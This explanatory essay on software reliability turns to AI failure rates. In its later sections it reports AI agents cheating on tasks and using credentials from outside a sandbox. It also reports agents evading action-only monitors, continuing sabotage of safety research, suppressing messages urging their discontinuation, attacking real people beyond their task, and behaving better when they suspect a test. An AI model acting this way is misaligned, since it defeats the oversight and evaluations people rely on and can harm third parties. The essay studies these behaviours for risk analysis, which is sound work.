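A worn pump can fail in conditions it previously withstood, but software doesn't wear out. If a program fails on a particular input in a particular state, it will fail whenever that input and state recur, until someone removes the fault. Some people conclude that statistics cannot describe software failures. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) reply in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* that a deterministic program can still be unpredictable. For example, a pseudo-random number generator always returns the same number for the same prompt, but nobody can practically work out that number without running the program.

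For most programs the uncertainty has simpler sources. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, says that nobody knows which inputs would make the program fail or which inputs it will receive. Suppose that a program has a million possible inputs and always fails on the same 200. It fails once in 5,000 uses if every input is equally likely, but once in ten if a disturbance at the plant makes those 200 inputs a tenth of everything it receives.

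This is a special case of the averaging formula for crews. Once a context c specifies the input and the state in full, the conditional rate P(F|c) for a program is either 1 or 0, so the formula reduces to

P(F) = Σ P(c)

where the sum runs only over the contexts in which the program fails. The program's faults determine which contexts those are, and its surroundings determine how often they occur.

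A full description of the state must include more than the program's own data. Ladkin and colleagues point out that some statements in the programming language C do different things depending on the compiler, the software that translates code for the machine. Heat or humidity can also cause intermittent faults in a processor. A tester who cannot reproduce a failure may therefore have missed part of the state.

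### Error-forcing contexts for software

In *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems*, Garrett and Apostolakis (1999) based a risk assessment method on this determinism. They argue that software fails when it meets a context for which its designers did not properly prepare it, rather than "randomly". George Apostolakis, a nuclear risk analyst, later chaired the NRC's advisory subcommittee on digital systems.

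ATHEANA's term "error-forcing context" has also been applied to software. It suits programs better than people, because a program fails every time such a context occurs, while a crew usually only becomes more likely to take an unsafe action.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in June 1996, used guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so a number grew too large for the space the program reserved for it, and the program shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. Anyone who relied on the software's record on Ariane 4 would have expected a very low failure rate, but the software was certain to fail on Ariane 5's flight path.

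To find such contexts in advance, Garrett and Apostolakis combined event trees and fault trees with the Dynamic Flowgraph Methodology, which models how a program and the equipment around it affect each other over time. As Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues summarise in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, Garrett and Apostolakis required a risk assessment to represent all the hazardous states of the system, model how the software moves the system from one state to another, and trace a failure back to the states that preceded it.

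In an invented example, a program reads the water level in a tank once a minute and closes the inlet valve if the level is 90 percent or higher. The analyst traces an overflow backwards to the conditions that could cause it. The tank can overflow only if the level is below 90 percent at one reading and reaches 100 percent before the next. One pump raises the level by 5 percent a minute, too slowly to cause an overflow. Two pumps together raise it by 15 percent, so the tank will overflow if both are running and a reading falls between 85 and 90 percent, even though the program does exactly what its specification requires. Neither condition is enough alone, and analysts call such a minimal combination of conditions a prime implicant.

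The designers can use the result to improve the program, for example by making it read the level more often, but the result is less useful for estimating failure probabilities. Designers who learn of a dangerous context will normally correct the program, so the remaining failure probability comes from contexts that nobody has found. The search can also find only combinations of variables in the analyst's model. If the model leaves out the second pump, the search will not find the overflow.

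### What the failure records showed

The NRC wanted to know which of two interpretations of software failure its risk models should follow. Under the "software-centric" interpretation, failure is a property of the program itself, while under the "system-centric" one, a failure has meaning only within the system that uses the program. Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which did much of the NRC's research on digital systems, looked for an answer in records of real failures in *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience* (2006).

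They searched American nuclear plants' event reports from 1984 to 2005 for the word "software". The search returned 175 reports, of which 106 described a software failure, and they added 7 that the search had missed. These 113 reports came from 71 reactor units. They also collected 48 events, including the Ariane 5 failure, from other sources, but chose them for their importance or interest, so those events cannot support statistics.

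Chu and colleagues classified the 45 plant reports from the last ten years in more detail. In 31 of them, the program kept running and produced wrong results that were not evident. The most common cause, in 16 cases, was a fault in the requirements, typically a function missing from the specification. This is good evidence against studying a program in isolation, because a program can pass every test against its specification and still be wrong for the plant.

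They concluded that failures occur when an error-forcing context triggers a fault, and that failures are as frequent as the triggering events. Analysts can therefore treat such contexts as arriving at random and give the software a failure rate. Chu and colleagues found "no contradiction" between the two interpretations. An estimate from realistic operating or test data already accounts for the surroundings, since it describes either one mode of operation or an average over several. But they agreed that an analysis that ignored the surrounding system would miss many error-forcing contexts.

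The idea of a triggering context does not fit some of the records well, because the programs had been wrong from the day they started running and nobody noticed for years. Chu and colleagues describe the error-forcing context in these cases as the normal operation of the plant, which leaves the term with almost no meaning. They also consider a constant failure rate a reasonable approximation. This is plausible while the program and its surroundings stay the same, but 12 of the 45 failures came from operation and maintenance, mostly from changes to software that had been working.

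They warned against calculating a failure rate from events, because any particular event will probably never happen again. Event reports, like accident files, also leave out successes.

At least 29 of the 113 reports involved dependent failures, in which one failure causes others or several parts fail from the same cause. Safety systems often have several identical channels so that one can fail without disabling the system. But if all the channels run the same program on the same readings, a context that causes one to fail will cause the others to fail too.

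The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was less worried. It had reviewed 322 events in digital systems and found that failures of several systems from a common software cause were not prevalent, according to the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee* (2009). The two reviews don't directly contradict each other, because "dependent failure" is a broader category than failure from a common software cause. EPRI's speaker also said that its team had debated at length how to define terms such as "defect" and "failure", so counts of software failures depend on definitions too.

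### The operational profile and 3,000 trials

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied software reliability at City University in London, also treated software as deterministic, but they defended failure probabilities. In *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), they explain that engineers call software failures "systematic" because a fault produces the same failure whenever its trigger recurs. Users, however, experience a series of failures at times they cannot predict. If testers knew which future inputs would cause a failure, they could fix the fault.

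On their account, a failure probability is meaningful relative to an operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) recommend estimating the failure probability from randomly generated test cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. Testers do not need to know what faults the program has or which contexts trigger them.

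If a program fails with probability p on an input drawn from the profile, the probability that it passes n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If the true failure probability were 0.001 or higher, a run of 3,000 successes would happen no more than about 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call 0.001 the 95 percent upper limit, and for large n the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 0.001, which would also require a judgement about which failure rates were plausible before the trials.

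Littlewood and Strigini give the figure for 99 percent confidence, which is about 4,600 trials. The number of trials rises in proportion to the reliability that the testers want to show:

| Upper limit on the failure probability | Failure-free trials for 95 percent confidence | Failure-free trials for 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

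This arithmetic affects what a regulator can reasonably require. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in England originally had to fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, people doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, and a new analysis of the whole plant showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Flight control software for airliners is supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Correcting a program can also invalidate the evidence already collected, because Britain's nuclear industry treats a changed program as a new one and requires its reliability to be demonstrated from the beginning.

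The bound assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they noticed only half, 3,000 apparent successes would support a limit of 0.002 instead of 0.001. Testers could plausibly miss failures, since 31 of the 45 programs in the Brookhaven review produced wrong results that were not evident. The trials also have to reproduce both the program's inputs and its states. Littlewood and Strigini note that a computer can store an error and fail only after a long period of correct service. Thousands of short trials, each starting from a restart, could miss such a fault.

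The limit applies only to the profile used in testing. The program with 200 bad inputs has a failure probability of 0.0002 when all its inputs are equally likely, and it would pass 3,000 trials from that profile about 55 percent of the time. The testers would then correctly report a limit of 0.001, but during the disturbance that makes the bad inputs common, the program's failure probability would be 100 times that limit.

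Littlewood and Strigini largely accept this. They say that testers often have difficulty reproducing the conditions of actual use, and that some software changes how people work, which shifts its own profile. They also warn that success in one context is usually poor evidence about a similar one. An engineer who has seen a beam carry 9 tonnes and 10 tonnes can expect it to carry 9.5, but a program that handles the inputs 9 and 10 correctly may fail on 9.5. Their defence of failure probabilities therefore does not justify applying a number from one setting to another without checking that the profile is the same.

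### Brookhaven's "philosophical basis"

By 2008 the NRC had still not decided how to include software in its risk models. *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (2008) is an NRC transcript in which the agency's staff present a report on risk assessment for digital systems. The report did not quantify software failures because, the staff explained, the methods were too immature and specialists had reached no consensus. Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, objected that the report had left out "the most important thing of interest". Nine years earlier he had written that software behavior was not probabilistic, but he had never meant that risk analysts should ignore it.

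The subcommittee recommended further work, and the NRC asked Brookhaven to bring together an international panel of specialists in software reliability and risk assessment. The panel's task was to establish a "philosophical basis" for including software failures in risk models. According to the NRC's 2011 draft report, *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems*, the panel did so and agreed that reliability models of digital systems can include software failure rates and probabilities. Thieme and colleagues report that the panel also wanted any method to account for different types of bugs, fault-tolerance features, and dependencies between software and hardware.

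Agreement that software can have a failure probability did not provide a way to estimate it. The draft report found that most methods did not account for the specific contexts in which a program has to work. It also found that published studies often assumed that their test data matched the operational profile, with little explanation of how this was ensured. A digital system for shutting down a reactor should be at least as reliable as the analog system it replaces, which fails about once in 100,000 demands. According to the draft, it was unlikely that any existing method could confidently demonstrate this.

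Brookhaven then tried to combine the two approaches. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017), in *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, describe software failure as a deterministic mechanism in a random environment. They expected a protection system's failure probability to differ between accident sequences, because accidents such as a broken cooling pipe and a broken steam generator tube produce different patterns of temperature and pressure, which exercise different parts of the program.

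They tested a digital control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. They took accident sequences from the reactor's risk model and used a physical simulation to calculate how temperature, pressure and flow would change in each. They varied details such as the timing and type of equipment failures, and fed the simulated signals to the real control system to see whether it would order a shutdown.

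They found no fault in the program in 10,000 test cases. One case looked like a failure, but they could not reproduce it and traced it to the test equipment. A few shutdown signals came early or late, probably because the modules that convert electrical signals were slightly inaccurate. If all 10,000 cases count as successes, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability is about 0.0003. Counting the apparent failure as a real one would have raised the limit only modestly, to about 0.0005.

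### Knowing the profile of a rare accident

Both sides accept that a fault produces its failure deterministically, that the arrival of triggering conditions is uncertain, and that a failure probability needs a stated profile. But they disagree about how well analysts can know the profile in a serious accident.

Random testing includes few trials of rare conditions, which is part of the difficulty. If one kind of accident accounts for 1 in 1,000 demands on a protection system, about three of 3,000 random trials will involve it. Even if the program passes all three, its failure probability in that accident could be as high as 63 percent at the same level of confidence. Testers can solve this problem by running 3,000 separate trials for each important kind of accident. They then need the frequency of each accident only to calculate the average failure rate, and a risk model may be able to use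 the separate rates directly.

Some analysts have tried to use fewer trials by asking experts to judge how well a team developed its software. They use the experts' ratings to estimate how many faults remain, and then estimate a failure probability from that number. An NRC record of a later meeting shows that the advisory subcommittee was sceptical, partly because the experts might be biased and partly because it is hard to turn a number of faults into a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly objected that some faults cause failures far more often than others, so a program with ten faults that are almost never triggered is more reliable than a program with one fault that causes a failure every day.

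Separate trials also can't account for an accident that nobody has thought of, because test cases drawn from a risk model include only the conditions that the model covers. ATHEANA's developers had complained that these models usually assume a plant in which nearly everything works. If a plant's risk model assumed accurate gauges, testers could draw 10,000 cases from it without ever giving the software a false pressure reading like the one at Fort Calhoun. The kind of search that Garrett and Apostolakis proposed might find that context, and the testers could then add it to the profile, but someone would still have to estimate how often gauges read high during a leak.

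## How far AI failure rates move with circumstances

A test result for an AI component is a conditional rate, meaning the share of runs in which one model failed given the inputs, instructions and tools that the testers chose. Researchers can test twenty models in the same scenario, or give one model the same task a hundred times. The failure rates they find differ greatly between models in the same circumstances, and also change greatly when one model is tested in different circumstances. The size of that change depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction.

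In an invented example, Model A fails 2 percent of the time alone and 6 percent in a team, while Model B fails 10 percent of the time alone and 30 percent in a team. An analyst who adds effects would expect teamwork to raise B's rate by 4 points, as it did A's, and would attribute the other 16 points to an interaction between model and teamwork. An analyst who multiplies effects, as HRA does, would find no interaction, because teamwork triples both rates. The size of the interaction therefore depends partly on whether the analyst adds or multiplies effects.

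### Different models in the same scenarios

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often agents built on different models cheat in the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of how often it cheats. In November 2026, Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

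These gaps count against the strong claim that context alone produces behavior. The testers gave every model the same scenarios, so if only context mattered, the rates should have differed only by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. But a model with a lower average over the 25 scenarios isn't necessarily safer in each of them, and the ranking of two models could reverse from one scenario to the next, as it did for the two invented crews.

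Some of the difference between models may come from how testers detect failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed cheating by five models in its tests of hacking ability. It defined cheating in advance as going outside the scope of the task or taking an action that the rules prohibited. Another AI model read each run's reasoning and actions to count the cases, and AISI treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in its reasoning and then carried them out, which is easy for a monitor to catch. A model that cheated equally often without mentioning the rules might have a lower measured rate of cheating.

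A measured rate also depends on which runs are counted. In another AISI test, researchers asked models to get out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that could see only their actions. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, explains that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45 percent of its attempts, while earlier models stayed below 15 percent. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model succeeded in about 16 percent of all runs. Neither figure is comparable to Anthropic's 3.1 percent, because AISI asked the models to get out, while Anthropic counted going outside the sandbox as a failure.

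### One agent or a team of nine

The clearest evidence on interaction comes from an experiment that changed how the work was organised but kept the task the same. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had each of five Claude models build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one set-up a single agent did the whole job, and in another a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

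The instructions asked programs to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, so a low score reflects a choice to limit cost as well as any lack of skill. Defining failure as overspending would produce a quite different ranking of the programs.

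In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation, and this goal conflicted with a target for the number of views. The table gives the points that each model's safety score lost when a team replaced the single agent:

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
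| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview lost the most on one task and the least on the other. An analyst who had tested Sonnet 4.6 both as a single agent and in a team on the sepsis task, but Mythos Preview only as a single agent, would have expected the team to make almost no difference to Mythos Preview's result. Assuming that both models' results change by the same factor would have predicted the change no better than assuming they change by the same number of points.

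The table also allows a rough estimate of the size of the interaction. When there are two set-ups, the variance due to the interaction, divided by the variance due to the set-up itself, equals

(standard deviation of the losses ÷ average loss)²

On the sepsis task, the average loss is about 27 points with a standard deviation of about 22, so the interaction contributes roughly two thirds as much variance as the change of set-up. On the news task, the average loss is about 12 points with a standard deviation of about 5, so the interaction contributes about a sixth as much variance as the change of set-up. With around 30 runs for each model and set-up, a good part of the interaction on the news task could be due to chance.

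Srinivasan and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation between individual runs they could predict from the model and from the set-up, using six set-ups in all:

| Source of variation in the safety score | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 5% | 24% |
| Which set-up | 16% | 6% |
| Whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it | 15% | 2% |
| Everything else, including interaction and chance | 64% | 68% |

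The set-up mattered about three times as much as the model on one task, and the model mattered about four times as much as the set-up on the other. These results depend on which models and set-ups the researchers chose to compare, so neither is a general fact about AI. All five models came from one developer. Adding a model that treated every patient in every set-up would have increased the model's relative influence without changing how the others behaved, and adding a set-up that forbade treatment would have increased the set-up's.

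The third row concerns how the failures came about. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own part of the work, so in many runs no agent tried the finished program on real patient records. On the sepsis task, the gap between single agents and teams averaged 24 points across the models. It fell to 4 points when comparing runs that were alike in whether agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The researchers assigned the set-ups at random, so the set-up caused the 24-point gap. It is less certain that these behaviors explain the gap, because the researchers did not assign agents to test or not to test, and on the news task the same behaviors explained only 16 percent of the gap.

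Two changes to the team improved the average sepsis score in different ways. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system raised it by 26 points, mostly through more testing and fixing. Having the manager write a safety specification first raised it by 15 points without more testing, apparently because the agents made more cautious choices. Both together raised it by 32 points, less than the 41-point sum of their separate effects, so circumstances can interact with one another as well as with the model.

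### Varying twelve circumstances at once

HRA's multipliers are rarely based on much data, but researchers can measure how each factor affects AI models by setting the factors at random. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues did this at AISI in *Propensity Inference* (2026), with 23 models, 11 simulated workplaces and more than 600,000 runs. They measured how often a model did something the people in charge would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied 12 circumstances, including whether the model's goals conflicted with the humans' goals, whether humans would review its actions, and the scenario's date.

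Their formula resembles the one used in HRA, but it multiplies odds instead of probabilities:

odds of failure = baseline odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × … × ratio 12

The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs, a conflict of goals triples the odds, and an instruction to act independently quadruples them. Together, they raise the odds from 0.0204 to 0.245, which is a probability of about 20 percent. Multiplying the probability itself would give a similar figure, 24 percent. But if the baseline were 20 percent, multiplying the probability would give an impossible 240 percent, while multiplying the odds would give 75 percent.

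The four circumstances with the largest effects were a stated goal, a conflict of goals, an instruction to avoid conduct that humans would disapprove of, and an instruction about whether to act independently or consult people. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to a conflict of goals, although sensitivity varied considerably between models. Järviniemi and colleagues combined data from several models by giving each pair of model and workplace its own baseline but using the same ratios for every pair. The combined ratios are therefore averages that may not fit a particular model, just as the figure of 24 points is a poor guide to how much Mythos Preview or Sonnet 4.6 loses in a team.

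The baselines are weak evidence of how often models misbehave at work. The first versions of the tests typically produced no misbehaviour, so the researchers changed the scenarios until some appeared. They tried these changes on random combinations of models and circumstances to avoid favouring the effects they were looking for, which makes the ratios more trustworthy. But the absolute rates have the same weakness as rates from accident files, because the researchers adjusted the scenarios to produce failures.

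An earlier moment in the same run can also be part of the context. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. In a later round of tests, AISI found no model that began such sabotage unprompted. It then placed the models in the middle of runs in which sabotage had already started:

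| Model | Began sabotage unprompted | Actively continued it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

Only Opus 4.7 stays at zero when the context changes. A tester who had only the first column would call these models equally safe.

Some changes that seem important do not affect the failure rate. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's tests of hacking ability went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to give them the tools of a real attacker. AISI investigators later replayed the scenario with Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, and told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They reported in October that this did not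 lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

The correct multiplier for that information was close to 1, at least for this model in this scenario, though a risk analyst might well have chosen one far below 1. The result doesn't show how other changes to the context would affect the failure rate. After the incident, AISI tightened the controls on internet access and began to monitor its tests in real time. These measures can limit the harm regardless of what the model is inclined to do.

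### Rewording the question

Rewording a question without changing its meaning often affects whether a language model answers correctly, though it should make no difference to a competent person. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from six standard tests and wrote several versions of each, keeping only those that other models judged equivalent. Human annotators agreed with these judgements in about 97 percent of the pairs they checked. Whether a typical model answered correctly depended on the wording for 55 percent of the questions in a test of common misconceptions, 37 percent in a test of general knowledge, and between 20 and 24 percent in two mathematics tests and one on the use of software tools. The sixth test, on obscure facts, was so hard for these models that they got most questions wrong in every wording.

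Some of this could be random variation, since a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. To separate random variation from the effect of wording, the researchers gave four models seven wordings of each question and collected five answers to each wording. On the test of misconceptions, two answers by Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 percent of the time when it was different. Changing the wording had a larger effect than repeating the question in 11 of 12 such comparisons.

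An average score does not show how failures are distributed over questions. Suppose one model answers 80 percent of questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while another answers each question correctly in 80 percent of its wordings. Both score 80 percent. If five users each word a question in their own way, the first model answers all five correctly on 80 percent of questions. The second does so on only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, of questions, although it answers at least one user correctly on nearly all of them.

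Faghih and colleagues found real pairs of this kind. Two versions of Meta's Llama model had average scores within 0.1 points of each other on the general knowledge test. One was 10 points better at getting all five wordings of a question right, and the other was 9 points better at getting at least one right. A hospital that needs every answer correct should prefer the first, while a programmer who can check answers and retry should prefer the second.

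Most of the models in that study were small or fairly old. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested four newer ones and found much less sensitivity, though they measured choices rather than failures. Each model chose between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers varied the fixed number from 5 to 15 to find the point at which the model was indifferent. They then changed the order of the options, the form of the answer and the wording, with 37 versions that kept the same information and 31 that added an irrelevant sentence.

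Reversing the order of the options had no effect on the point of indifference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Rewording moved it by less than a hundredth of a token, once the researchers had set aside the fifth of the versions with the most extreme results. Claude Opus 5 moved by 0.95 tokens when the order changed, and by 1.46 when it saw all the fixed amounts together instead of one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but the scores measure how far the answers moved, so its higher scores mean that it was the least stable.)

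These results show that sensitivity to wording varies among language models, but the results may not extend far beyond gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they tend to calculate the expected value, which is the same in every wording. Many tasks offer no such calculation, and the researchers doubt that choices between lotteries will necessarily predict what an agent does in riskier work.

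### Repeating the task

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, even if nobody changes anything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests, one of general research and one of customer service. They switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where the developer allowed it. The results still varied because of small rounding differences in the computation, which depend on things like how busy the server is.

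They measured consistency on each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A model that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure describes how predictable the result is and says nothing about how good it is. By this measure consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better.

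In the same study, most models performed almost as well as before when the researchers made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, or renamed and reordered the data that the tools returned. Rewording the instructions lowered success rates considerably for some models and very little for others. An analyst who borrowed a list of performance-shaping factors from control rooms would probably rate broken equipment as serious and a paraphrased instruction as trivial, but for several of these agents the paraphrase did more harm than the tool failures.

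Faulty scoring can also make a model look unreliable. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service test, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models were more accurate on those tasks, though their consistency did not reliably improve. Their stated confidence also matched their results better, because the test no longer penalised them for confident, correct answers.

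Google researchers found a similar gap between single and repeated attempts in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. If every question had an independent 97 percent chance of success on each try, five tries would produce that drop, since 0.97⁵ is about 0.86. With more tries than that, a score of 86 percent would mean the failures were concentrated in a minority of questions. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the failure rates may be higher than on a random sample of easy questions.

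In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that inconsistency would stop mattering in unsupervised, high-stakes work only at an accuracy between 99.9 and 99.999 percent. An accuracy of 99.9 percent allows one failure in 1,000, which is at the low end of the nominal failure rates that HRA gives for skilled human actions. The researchers' tests were too small to demonstrate even that accuracy. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials, and 130 successes would support an upper limit on the failure rate no lower than about 2.3 percent, even if repeated runs of one task counted as independent.

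### When the model suspects a test

Testing is itself a context that some models recognise. In a test that AISI reported in December 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists such findings among several signs that AI agents are becoming harder to oversee.

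A model might behave well because it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that a model which can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless during testing and act differently in use. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was not being malicious when it behaved better under suspicion, and compared it to people who are on their best behaviour when they think someone cares. The motive matters little to a risk analyst, because the measured failure rate is too low either way.

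The averaging formula shows how large the error could be. Suppose that a model fails in 0.1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and 2 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and 5 percent of real ones, the two rates are

In testing: 0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002

In use: 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.02 ≈ 0.019

The failure rate in use is about ten times the rate in testing, although the model and its tasks are the same.

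Only the 96 percent in this example comes from a real test. That figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it has no suspicion, or that it is rarely suspicious in ordinary use. The model can also consider a possibility without believing it. If it considers the same possibility in most of its real work, the test reproduces that part of the context fairly well.

Comparing runs in which the model shows suspicion of a test with runs in which it doesn't is not much help when the second group is so small. In 100 test runs, about 4 would contain no sign of suspicion. If the model behaved well in all 4, its failure rate when it shows no suspicion could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 1,000 runs, there would be about 40 without suspicion, and good behavior in all of them would lower that limit to 7 percent. The runs without suspicion may also involve easier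 or more realistic tasks, and a model can recognize a test without saying so. In about 29 percent of its main behavioral tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of being tested, which its written reasoning did not mention.

In a more informative experiment, Anthropic's researchers suppressed those internal signals and found that Mythos Preview behaved somewhat worse, which suggests that awareness of being tested improves some results. The suppression may have missed other forms of awareness or disturbed the model in other ways, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

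In AISI's replay of the July incident, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not reduce the attacks. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it took the target for part of an exercise, though it may not have believed what it was told.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes it harder to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the context. In the same replay, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often said that they were being tested. Mythos 5.2, whose rate in Anthropic's sandbox was 3.1 percent, voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Some of its improvement over Mythos 5 on the same scenarios may therefore come from recognising the sandbox as a test. To find out how much of the improvement would carry over to real work, researchers could suppress the signs of awareness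 in both models and rerun the scenarios, or count the same kind of failure in ordinary use.

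## Whether the objections apply to AI components

Several proposals give AI components a failure rate, and some use the same arithmetic as a human error probability. A general failure rate for "a language model" has the same defects as a nominal rate for an operator. A rate for one version of one model on specified tasks is easier to defend because others can repeat the test.

### Failure rates that people have proposed

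In an early example, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, divide an AI system into five parts and multiply their reliabilities:

R(system) = R(data) × R(model) × R(computing) × R(software) × R(human)

If each part has a 0.99 chance of getting through a month without failing, the whole system has a chance of about 0.95. The formula assumes that the parts fail independently, which Mishra and colleagues concede may not hold in a highly integrated system. They suggest THERP for estimating human errors, so the result can include a human error probability.

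Mishra and colleagues applied their framework to incidents on OpenAI's public status page between May and October 2024. They attributed 17 of the 91 events to ChatGPT's software, about one every ten days. (Their table gives 9.8 failures per day, but 17 failures in 173 days is 0.098 per day.) Seven of the 17 were surges in demand. The rate depends on the load on OpenAI's servers in those months and on what the company posted. An analyst could use it to estimate how often ChatGPT is unavailable, but not how often it gives a wrong answer, which Mishra and colleagues also count as a failure.

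An undated web page, *Probability Priors*, is closer to the tables in an HRA handbook. It lists failure probabilities to use before anyone has observed a component at work: 0.01 percent for conventional code, 2.5 percent for a model trained for one narrow task, about 10 percent for a general language model and 20 percent for an agent. These cover accidents, and the page lists intentional misbehavior separately. The analyst then multiplies the probability by up to 4 for a complex task and by up to 5 for a sensitive domain. For an agent doing a very complex, safety-critical task, the result is 0.2 × 4 × 5 = 4, or 400 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

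The page describes its 10 percent figure as a typical error rate on complex tasks, then doubles it if the task is complex, so the analyst counts complexity twice. The domain multiplier is also hard to justify. High stakes make a failure more harmful, but the page gives no reason to think they make it more likely. Its listed limitations are that most of the figures are extrapolations, that real rates depend heavily on the deployment, and that components may fail together.

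Some newer risk models specify their conditions much more fully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a question for estimating how much a language model would help an attacker. The question specifies the attacker, the target, the step in the attack, the assumptions, and the model's capability, given as the hardest benchmark task it can solve consistently. The answer is a clearly defined probability that the attacker succeeds, though not a failure rate for the model. It is still a judgement, and checking it would require observing such attackers at work.

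### Whether testers can define failure in advance

Classical PRA assumes that analysts can largely identify the ways a system could fail before it does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that this approach works well for engineered systems with well-understood components. Nobody has a list of the ways a general-purpose model could fail, but testers can still write a criterion for failure on a particular task. Programming should be one of the easiest cases, since software can check whether a program works.

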